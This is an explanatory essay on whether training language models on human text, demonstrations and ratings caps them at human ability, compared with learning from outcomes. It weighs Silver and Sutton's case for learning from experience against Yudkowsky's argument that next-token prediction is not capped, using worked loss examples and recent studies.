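# Does learning from human demonstrations limit what language models can do, compared with learning from outcomes?

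## What the question asks, and where a language model's training signal comes from

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve a score. The score is first based on text that people wrote. Later it is based on examples and ratings that people supply and, in recent models, also on results that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

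Researchers disagree about whether learning from human sources limits a model to human ability, and about whether learning from outcomes removes that limit. If human sources do impose this limit, progress from more human text should level off near human ability, and any further progress has to come from another source.

### The stages of training

Developers begin with random parameters and a very large body of text, including web pages, books, encyclopedias and computer code. In next-token prediction, the model receives the text so far and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then scores the model on the probability it gave to the token the author actually wrote. No person grades the output, because the author already supplied the answer by writing the sentence, often years before and with no thought of AI. Some of this text records things that no author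 decided, such as match results or instrument readings, so even here the score depends partly on events in the world. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

The model is next fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are records of someone performing a task, such as a request for a summary together with a good summary. Given the request, the model predicts the recorded answer token by token and is scored by the same rule as before. This is imitation learning, because the score measures agreement with the record, and an answer better than the demonstrator's does not score higher for being better. The demonstrator no longer has to be human. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes developers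 using larger "teacher" models to write instructions and answers where there are too few human examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards the ones that score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes indirectly from people. They compare answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then serve as the score for training the language model. Van Duijn and colleagues note that developers increasingly use a stronger AI model, rather than people, to supply the preferences, because human raters are slow and expensive.

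RL can also use an outcome reward, a score that depends only on how the attempt turned out. It is usually called a verifiable reward when an automatic check computes it. In the method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model writes several answers to one problem, a checking program gives each a +1 or a −1, and training makes the answers that did better than the rest of their group more probable. No one shows the model how to reach a correct answer. People still choose the problems and write the checks, and for many mathematics problems they also supply the answer key, so the world supplies the score only to a degree. It largely does so when the test is whether a program runs, and less so in the training of K2-Horizon, a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. According to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the largest model practised in sandboxes,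 with search engines and with simulated users, and a verifier scored how each attempt ended.

### The next-token loss

Training by prediction uses a loss, which is a score to be pushed down. For a text of N tokens, the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true next token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all tokens before i)

Take the sentence "Seven times eight is fifty-six", count each word as one token, and invent some probabilities.

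| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus log (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| times | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| eight | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| fifty-six | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The last column adds up to 10.13, and dividing by five gives a loss of 2.03. Researchers often report the exponential of this number, the perplexity, which is about 7.6 here. This means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.6 equally likely tokens. Nearly half the total comes from "Seven", which skill at arithmetic could not help the model predict. Training rewards correct arithmetic only slightly, because only the last token tests multiplication. If the model raised its probability for that token from 0.80 to 0.99, the loss would fall by just 0.04.

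Suppose one writer in ten gets this product wrong and puts "fifty-four". A model that gives 0.9 to "fifty-six" and 0.1 to "fifty-four" has an expected loss of 0.33 on that token. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is better at arithmetic but has a higher expected loss, 0.47, because its loss is 4.61 whenever "fifty-four" appears. In general, the expected loss equals the unpredictability of the text itself plus a term for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, meaning how often each token follows the preceding text, whether or not the arithmetic is correct. The gap term is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The true probabilities depend on the preceding text. After the opening of a printed multiplication table, "fifty-four" almost never follows, so the best prediction gives it a much lower probability.

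The same model can be used to predict text or to generate it. During training, the program always gives the model the true text so far, even where the model had given a different token a higher probability. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model is then continuing its own output, including any early mistakes.

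Whoever runs the model also sets a sampling temperature, which controls how strongly it favours its most probable outputs. At a temperature of 1, it samples from its probabilities unchanged, so the model that matched the writers exactly will put "fifty-four" one time in ten, as they do. At 0.5 it makes this error about one time in eighty, and close to zero it almost never does. The parameters are the same in all three cases, so how accurately a model predicts writers does not by itself determine how well it performs when it writes.

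### What "limit" can mean

An invented example helps separate three things people mean by a limit. In it, a model trains on hospital records that each contain a doctor's diagnosis. Some also contain a pathologist's later finding of what the patient really had.

The training objective may limit a model by no longer rewarding improvement beyond human level. When the next token is part of the doctor's diagnosis, the loss is lowest for a model that predicts what this doctor will write, mistakes included, so a model that gave a more accurate diagnosis would have a higher loss. If the token is instead part of the pathologist's finding, the loss keeps falling as the model improves, even after it has surpassed the doctors. One body of text can contain both kinds of token, and the loss formula alone does not give their proportion.

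The limit may also lie in what the model learns. Even if the objective rewards knowing more than the doctors knew, the model may not learn it. There may be too few records, the model may be too small, or the pattern may appear only in an experiment that nobody ran. The claim that the trained model learns no more than its sources knew is about its parameters, so supporting or refuting it takes evidence from trained models.

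A model's internal computation need not resemble its training objective. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares next-token prediction with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced brains that can do mathematics without thinking about either. The essay cites researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who examined how their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude tracks its position in the line on spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those curves. No one had written that procedure into the objective. The example is good evidence that "it only predicts the next token" is a poor description of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that a model can do more than the people who wrote its training text, since anyone can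 count the characters in a line.

The model may also have learned the pathologist's pattern without showing it. In its training text, a doctor's opinion follows a request for a diagnosis, so the model responds to such a request with a doctor's opinion. It "knows" better only in the sense that another way of questioning it, or of reading its internal numbers, would yield the better answer. Experimenters therefore cannot tell from a poor test score whether a model never learned the pattern or learned it without showing it. If the score rises after more training, the training may have added an ability or only brought out an existing one.

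### Which humans

"Human ability" also needs a definition. It can mean what a typical person can do, what the best person in a field can do, or everything humanity knows. A model can surpass a typical person, and then each specialist outside the specialist's own field, simply by having read more than anyone has time to read. Van Duijn and colleagues report that leading models score above 85 to 90 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and beat the human expert baseline. But somebody already knew the answer to every question on such a test, so it can't show that a model exceeds what humanity knows, even if the model beats individual experts.

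Passing the third yardstick requires an answer nobody had. The launch post for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's current flagship model, reports a possible example. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to establish 186. If the proof holds, the result passes the third yardstick on one narrow point, but it doesn't show which stage of training made it possible.

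### How much current models rely on each stage

The open developers give the clearest figures. *K2-Horizon* reports that its largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens by next-token prediction, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen text under the same objective. The final fine-tuning on demonstrations used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the number used in the first two stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard rule of thumb that computation is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, which puts the first stage at about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. RL is harder to compare, because the model has to generate each token before it can learn from it, which takes more computation than learning from existing text. The K2 Team reports the length of RL in days, 4.7 compared with 8.6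 for the demonstrations. It ran separate RL training for five kinds of task in parallel, and the 4.7 days count only the longest chain. The team lists no stage for this model in which people rate answers.

"Human text" is also a loose description of the training data. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, written or rewritten by models, for the prediction stage alone. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has also blurred the line between copying and learning from results. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained specialist models with demonstrations and then RL, and replaced a later stage of mixed RL with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives each token in them. This is imitation, but the teacher can be a model that got its skill from rewards. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports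 initial training on 45 trillion tokens followed by demonstrations, RL and distillation, with no new algorithm after the first stage. Those later stages changed only in their data. DeepSeek automated the production of tasks and practice environments, and used more of both during RL.

The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but gives no amounts in its account of data and training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest option on the form. That total combines web pages, synthetic text, and the prompts and preference data used in reinforcement learning. For the later Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) mentions "substantial post-training",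 meaning everything after the prediction stage, but gives no breakdown. These documents don't disclose what share of the computation goes to reinforcement learning, how many human ratings are still used, or how much of the reward comes from automatic checks. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute such gaps to commercial interest. They also leave open whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from the first stage, with the later stages only giving it a usable form.

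Because the amounts are unknown, people have argued from principle and from experiments with smaller or open systems. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that human data and human judgement set a ceiling that a system can pass only by learning from its own experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, argues that predicting human text has no ceiling at human ability, because predicting what a person will write can take more skill than writing it. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed Sutton, sees human data as a starting point and thinks a model that has absorbed it can then learn from results.

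## The case that human data and human approval set a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay for an MIT Press book, Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems will soon learn mostly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting and seeing what happens. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and Sutton invented several basic methods of reinforcement learning. They grant that imitation gave language models a breadth that the game-playing programs never had, but they first claim that imitation alone "likely cannot" take a model past human ability in many important fields. They later write that agents trained by reinforcement learning built around human ratings "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", a stronger claim that their arguments support less well.

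### What human text can't supply

A new theorem, technology or scientific discovery is by definition missing from what people have already written, so a model that learns only from that writing has no example of it. Silver and Sutton conclude that human data cannot supply such discoveries.

The conclusion also requires that a model can't produce what its data doesn't contain. This is false in simple cases, since a model that has learned to multiply can give the product of two numbers that no one has ever multiplied together. Proving a new theorem is a much harder case of the same kind, because the theorem follows from axioms already in the data, even if the search for a proof is very long. Finding out whether a new drug works is different, because someone usually has to test it on patients. Sutton makes much the same distinction in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025.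 When Patel asked him about models that win medals in mathematics, he replied that mathematics is a matter of computing consequences, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". So the argument is stronger for facts that no one has observed than for theorems, although theorems come first in the essay's list of examples.

Silver and Sutton also argue that a learner outgrows any fixed body of data. They count data as high-quality only if it can still improve a strong system, and a model finds less of it in the same data as it gets stronger, just as a chess primer helps a beginner but teaches a grandmaster nothing. Further progress then needs a source that gets harder as the learner improves. The learner's own attempts can provide this, because a player that practises against itself faces a stronger opponent as it gets better. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, started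 with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more.

The same reasoning applies to synthetic data, because the learner will also outgrow any fixed procedure for generating it. Silver and Sutton add that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, but it does assume that a model has nothing left to learn from a text once it performs as well as the author. That is doubtful for a text that reports what happened, because a model can learn more from it than the author understood.

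Silver and Sutton's remaining argument about data is that models learn human errors from it. A model trained to reason as people do, or to match experts' answers, also learns the experts' mistaken assumptions. They suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of a god's will, one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton conclude that a model without access to such results becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

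The last step in the series is an odd choice, since physicists still use quantum mechanics. The history also shows that the texts of a period can contain evidence against its theories. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain, more than fifty years before Einstein explained it. A model trained on the texts of 1900 would have had to predict both those observations and the textbooks. It may not have been able to find Einstein's theory from them, and for many questions nobody had yet run the deciding experiment, so reading alone could not have settled them.

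### Approval given before the result is known

Silver and Sutton argue that RLHF adds a further limit because it usually relies on what they call prejudgement, in which a rater decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. If the rater underrates a strategy, it gets a low score, so the model cannot learn to use it, however well it would have worked.

Suppose, as an invented example, that physiotherapists compare two exercise plans for back pain. Seven in ten prefer plan A, but patients recover faster on plan B. The usual reward model gives each plan a score r and assumes that

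P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If raters prefer plan A to a better plan B 70% of the time, the reward model has to score A higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to fit their preference. Reinforcement learning then makes plan A more probable. If the model tries plan B by chance, training makes it less likely to do so again, so more training reinforces the error. The ceiling is set by what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do themselves, just as many people can pick the better of two songs without being able to write either.

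Silver and Sutton would replace these scores with a *grounded reward*, a signal that comes from the environment as a consequence of what the agent did. In their examples, a health assistant learns from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials from measurements of strength. The signal can also come from a person. Someone who eats a cake and says it tastes good is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who calls the cake good after reading the recipe is prejudging it. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton concede that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns everything from experience and people are part of that experience.

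Grounded reward is therefore narrower than verifiable reward. A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem against a key, but Silver and Sutton count this as learning from human data if experts supplied the key, because the model could learn the experts' errors. Their own examples are less strict, so in practice grounding comes in degrees. People write the exams that the language tutor learns from, and the materials agent may take its measurements from a simulator, which people also wrote.

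Someone also has to choose which signal to reward. The essay proposes a second network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and the world into a single score. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user later reports being. A small amount of human data then directs a large amount of learning from measurements. The proposal needs this correction because a drug that slows the heart could improve the heart rate measurement without making anyone fitter. But the correction works only if the user notices that something is wrong. This partly restores the limit set by human raters, although the user judges after living with the result. The essay says there is no guarantee that the goals will end up right.

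Grounding also takes time. Scoring an answer against a key takes a fraction of a second, but Silver and Sutton point out that a drug trial can't finish overnight, however well it is designed. They suggest that such delays may slow AI systems' self-improvement.

### What a person would say, and what will happen

In the interview with Patel, Sutton raises a more basic problem than a shortage of data. He argues that language models don't acquire a model of the world, by which he means something that predicts what will happen. They learn from records of a situation and of what a person did in it, so they can predict what a person would say. In his view, they mimic people, who do have a model of the world.

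He then argues that this leaves language models without anything to be right about:

- To know something, or even to have a good first guess, there must be some way of finding out whether it is true.
- In reinforcement learning the reward provides this, because the right action is the one that brings reward. In a model of the world, the next observation provides it.
- When a language model says something in conversation, nothing that follows shows it whether this was the right thing to say, and its training never defined a right thing to say.
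- So the model has no ground truth, and what it took from human text can't serve as prior knowledge for later learning, because there is no truth for that knowledge to be about.

Patel objected that a model can say what a user will probably say next if asked, and that next-token prediction already involves making a prediction and adjusting to the surprise. Sutton replied that the model may answer the question correctly but won't change when the user says something other than what it predicted. He also sees the next token as the model's own action rather than the world's response to it. He doesn't accept next-token prediction as a goal either, because predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes.

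The disagreement is partly about which stage of training each side has in mind. During pretraining, a model meets Sutton's requirement for a predictor because it adjusts to each token that follows. When the text is a recorded conversation, the model has to predict both speakers, so it also learns how people respond. Other tokens, such as the pathologist's findings in the hospital records, depend on what happened. The objective therefore rewards more than predicting what a person would say.

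Sutton's objection fits a model in use much better, since its parameters usually stay fixed and a surprising reply only adds to the text the model is working from. He is also right that a model which only predicts never takes an action and observes the result. This can matter a great deal when, for example, doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients. The records will show that patients on the drug often die, and a model could predict those records perfectly without knowing what the drug does. Trying the drug on patients chosen at random would separate its effect from the doctors' choices.

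### A world bigger than any model

Patel also asked Sutton how a system could pick up everything a new employee learns about a company and its clients. Sutton answered with the *big world hypothesis*, which he developed with his former student Khurram Javed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports their 2024 version, which holds that in many decision-making problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. Such an agent can't store the best response to every situation. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023) reported an early version in its notice of a talk by Javed.

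Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, gives the fullest explanation. Sutton says the world is bound to be more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems could not model each other completely, since each would be as complex as the other. Every agent therefore has to approximate the world, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to keep learning after it gets there. Building a larger model doesn't remove the problem, because the computing power that makes one agent larger also makes the rest of the world more complex.

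*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this idea. It treats the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, and proves that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is in the same position as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis with the opposing "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that some underlying function produces reality and that larger models approximate it ever more closely. If that is correct, a model trained on enough tasks should cope with the real world without further learning.

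The big world hypothesis gives a reason to expect that a model with fixed parameters will do worse in a particular place than an equally capable model that keeps learning there, whether it first learned from people or from rewards. For example, a fixed model could be better at diagnosis than every living doctor and still lack information about how one clinic keeps its records. The hypothesis can't show that human data limits a model to human ability, because people, like models, are small compared with the world.

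Sutton and Javed use the hypothesis to reject synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". Part of their objection is that the program that generates the data is small compared with the world and will leave things out, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what other people are thinking. Javed's main concern is that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. He imagines a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could generate suitable training data. If the drone learned from its own flights, they wouldn't need to.

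Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers at those companies probably had to correct the simulator several times after comparing it with real roads. Those engineers were learning from experience, and he wants the system to do that learning itself. He accepts simulators if the agent builds them from its own experience and corrects them when they turn out wrong.

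The objection is weaker for synthetic data that doesn't depend on people at every step. DeepSeek, for instance, automated the production of tasks and practice environments for V4.1-Flash. Javed could still say that the expertise of the people who designed this automation limits it. But if a program can check a task's solution, no one needs to know the solution in advance, which removes much of the difficulty in his drone example.

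### What they concede, and the companies they founded

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that "prior knowledge can help" and that there is no reason in principle why it should conflict with learning. Javed went further and said that developers may do as much initial training as they like. The "big disagreement", he said, is that the models then stop learning. Javed's objection is much narrower than the claim in the 2025 essay, because a model could start with all the text people have written and still satisfy him by learning from experience afterwards.

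The stronger objection to starting from human data is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that methods using growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge. He admitted to Patel that a researcher could always start with human knowledge and then switch to a scalable method. But he said this has always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in. He thinks language models fit both descriptions, because they used enormous computing power to absorb human knowledge. He also called the lesson an observation about one period, which need not hold for the next seventy years.

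Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network learned earlier. They plan to give every parameter its own learning rate and to have the system learn those rates. Most would be tiny, so that a new example changes only a few parameters. They would combine this with continual backprop, an earlier method that Sutton helped publish, which keeps adding random units to the network so that it doesn't lose its ability to learn. Javed doesn't think developers could add these methods to an existing language model, because the system has to learn how to learn from the start. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better. Sutton hopes to have the new learning method working "in the next couple years".

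Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based on the same view. Neither company seems to have published results from such a system yet. The best evidence for their position still comes from older work on games and proofs, where the rules are known and a program can score every attempt.

### Whether language models can innovate

In *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation* (2023), the developmental psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue that language models are good at passing on what a culture already knows, but that finding out something new takes the kind of exploration that children do. Yiu said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* that models can summarise conventional wisdom but can't change or improve it as a young human can. The psychologists treat imitation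 and innovation as two abilities that children combine, whereas Sutton told Patel that infants learn by trying things and that imitation is a small addition at most.

*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes a study that used everyday objects to compare imitation with innovation. In the innovation version, a participant has to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler has similar uses to a compass but won't draw a circle, the teapot will, and the stove is irrelevant. In the imitation version, the participant picks the object that goes best with a compass. Humans scored 84.9 per cent on imitation and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 83.3. On innovation, adults scored 95.7 per cent, children 85.2, GPT-4 75.9 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo 58.9. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

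Yiu and her colleagues took these results as a sign that learning from text may not be enough for tool innovation. Gjerde and colleagues point out that children trailed adults by 10.5 percentage points, more than the 9.3 points by which GPT-4 trailed children, and that nobody took the children's lower scores to mean they can't innovate. They ran a similar experiment with twenty new problems, four objects to choose from and 100 British adults. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to name an object straight away, it scored 12 to 14 points below the adults, depending on the sampling temperature. When prompted to assess each object first, it scored 85 per cent, less than one point below the adults.

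The parameters were the same under both prompts, so most of the gap came from what the model showed rather than what it had learned. This seriously weakens the case for citing the 2023 scores as a limit on text-trained models. The newer result doesn't establish much about discovery, though. Choosing a teapot from a short list takes common knowledge of round objects, while the hard part of inventing something is often coming up with the options.

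*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) comes closer to that situation with a game about locked doors. The model can examine doors, getting a random key each time, until it has all the keys. It can also combine the right two fragments into a machine that produces the key to any door, but no one tells it to build one. With ten doors, the model is allowed about 47 actions, 1.2 times the number that brute force takes on average. Larger models generally opened all the doors more often. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the largest Qwen3.5 model in the test built it less often than one about a seventh of its size. The larger models were good at collecting the fragments and at using the machine once they had it, but they were less likely to combine the fragments.

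The game measures what models are inclined to do more than what they can do, and in some versions brute force is the better strategy. The experimenters didn't test any people, so the results can't show whether the models are more or less inventive than humans. Claude models were trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so this evidence isn't enough to attribute the results to either one.

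## The case that predicting human text is not capped at human ability

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a model can still learn from a text once it writes as well as the author. Yudkowsky uses "GPT", OpenAI's name for its language models, to mean any model that learns by predicting the next token. Such a predictor has to give a high probability to the words a particular person wrote, while an imitator, in his sense, only has to produce text that a person might have written.

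Both descriptions can fit the same training. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop RLHF, replied under the post that people who talk about "imitation" mostly mean models of this kind. Yudkowsky argues that the word makes the task sound easier than it is. He imagines someone who is asked for random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying this takes no skill, but a listener who could give "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent after hearing the first three words would need to know an enormous amount about the speaker. Such a listener could also imitate the speaker convincingly while being cleverer than the speaker.

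### Why the order of a text matters

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. The writer of the entry "10403, 101, 103" chose 101 and 103 and multiplied them. If each number is one token, the reader sees the product first and has to predict the smaller factor, which can't be more than 101 because two larger primes would multiply to more than 10403.

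There are 26 primes up to 101. A reader who can't factor, and who treats them all as equally likely, gives the true one a probability of 1/26. The loss is then log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. (A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2. With natural logarithms, the same loss is 3.26.)

| What the reader can do | Primes still possible | Loss on "101", in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the factor is at most 101 | 26 | 4.70 |
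| Rules out 2, 3 and 5 at a glance | 23 | 4.52 |
| Tries every prime below 50 | 11 | 3.46 |
| Factors the number | 1 | 0 |

A person can write a number followed by its prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model predicting that text in order can keep lowering its loss until it learns to factor. The loss falls a little with each prime the model learns to rule out. Training changes a model in small steps, so it works best when partial skill already lowers the loss.

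If the entry reads "101, 103, 10403" instead, predicting it no longer requires factoring. No skill helps predict the two primes, since the writer could have picked any, and predicting the product then takes only multiplication. A perfect predictor has the same total loss in both orders, because the primes and the product determine each other. A reader who can multiply but not factor matches the perfect predictor only when the primes come first.

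Factoring 10403 doesn't take superhuman ability, but nobody has published a practical method for factoring products of primes hundreds of digits long. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't predict those entries. Partial skill doesn't help much, since ruling out a few small primes leaves nearly all the candidates. The example shows that a predictor may need more skill than the writer did, but not that training will supply it.

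Yudkowsky makes the same point with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length, and a good one is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can choose some texts, compute their hashes and list each hash before its text, but a model that predicts the texts from the hashes has to reverse the function. He contrasts this with training a model to fool a second network that is trained to distinguish the model's output from real examples. That model could invent a text, compute its hash and print the hash first. Christiano disagreed with the contrast, because such a model would face at least as hard a task if it were given the hash and had to complete it.

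### Records of things the writer didn't understand

Lists of hashes are rare, so Yudkowsky's argument matters more in practice for text that reports events, such as a news story or the results section of a scientific paper. The writer only had to report what happened, as with the pathologist's findings in the hospital records. A model that has read only the methods section has to work out the result, which perhaps no person could have done beforehand.

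The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, which discusses the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe spent the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later used those records to discover that planets move in ellipses, a law Brahe never found. The piece imagines a model that has read only texts from before 1602, has never heard of Brahe, and has to predict each number in his journal. Occasionally, Mars appears to stop and move backwards across the sky. The model's loss is lower if it predicts when this will happen, so training strengthens whatever parts of the model help it do so, although Brahe couldn't have explained them.

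This is a better example than the hashes because we know the records contained enough information for Kepler to find the law. But a model can predict the planets fairly well with the wrong theory. One circular orbit that Kepler tried missed some of Brahe's positions by about eight minutes of arc, roughly a quarter of the Moon's width. So finding the ellipse, rather than a good set of circles, would improve a model's predictions only in the last digits of the numbers. The online material itself says that language models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet", and cites studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

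AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from the summer of 2026, adapts another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. Doctors record cases of a new disease they don't understand. In one record, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and then develops a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", while a model that keeps improving eventually has to form something like a theory of the disease. The argument depends heavily on the model continuing to improve, because statistics about which symptoms occur together can lower the loss a long way before a theory is of any use.

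Some text on the internet comes from processes that already exceed human ability. Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.* uses the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. Even if a human put the games online, a model that played at Stockfish's level would predict the moves better than one that played like a grandmaster. Nardo argues that human text depends on everything its writers observed or copied down, so a perfect model of the text would have to include much more than the writers. This answers the objection that a model could predict the text by modelling the people who wrote it, and so needs no more knowledge than they have. Nardo doesn't claim that a language model can learn to play like Stockfish.

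### Predicting other people's mistakes

A language model has a lower loss when it expects the errors a writer makes. Silver and Sutton treat this as a way for human mistakes to enter the model. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because predicting someone's mistakes requires understanding both the subject and the person. He compares the model to an actress playing that person, who can reproduce the person's errors without being as prone to them.

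Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, pointed out under Yudkowsky's post that this depends on the kind of error. If a person makes the same error systematically, the simplest way to predict it is often to reproduce the faulty reasoning, so the model may contain that reasoning. Random slips have no pattern that a model could use to predict them. The actress is therefore a good comparison only for a model that has learned both the correct method and when people depart from it. The loss formula doesn't guarantee that a model learns both, since it can predict a common error from its frequency alone.

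Yudkowsky also mentions the time that writing takes. People write some texts over hours or days and publish only the result, whereas a model has a fixed amount of computation for each token. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the same online material as the Brahe example, describes a transcript in which a physics student asks a professor a question. The professor thinks in silence before answering, so the model has to predict the answer without seeing any of the thinking. This makes the task harder than it looks, but it is also a reason to doubt that the model will succeed. If the professor needed ten minutes, a few hundred steps of computation may not be enough.

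### Extrapolating to someone wiser

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a different argument in *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, a March 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance, Sutskever proposed asking a sufficiently good model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he argued that the model could extrapolate to their behaviour from what it has learned about how thoughts, feelings and ideas produce behaviour in ordinary people. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

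Yudkowsky's argument is about what the loss rewards on existing text, while Sutskever's is about what a model will do when asked for text that nobody has written, where the training data can't be used to check the extrapolation. The model might continue a real trend from weaker to stronger reasoning, or it might equally produce what ordinary people imagine a wise person would say, since the training text contains plenty of that too. Similarly, a novelist can write a brilliant detective without being able to solve crimes, because the novelist chooses the culprit.

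The argument depends on models generalising well, and Sutskever has since become less confident that they do. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. He still described the training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", but said that the supply is limited and that developers would need a new recipe. He didn't withdraw the 2023 argument, but poor generalisation is a good reason to expect less from it, at least for models like those of 2025.

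### What the objective rewards and what training reaches

Kulveit agrees that next-token prediction is not capped at human level, but objects that this "tells you very little about what the system will do". Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the size of the prize is no guide to their chances. Models, like people, have limited resources and have to use them where they reduce error most efficiently. A model that could reverse hashes or guess "mongo" would need so much data and computation that, in Kulveit's view, imagining it only confuses people about real systems. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* put the burden of proof on Yudkowsky, because the post gives no reason to think that a model of realistic size, with a realistic amount of text, could ever predict so well.

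A defender of the post answered that the argument only requires that a model at human level can still lower its loss by getting better, even if it never predicts text perfectly. The factoring and Brahe examples show that this is true for some text.

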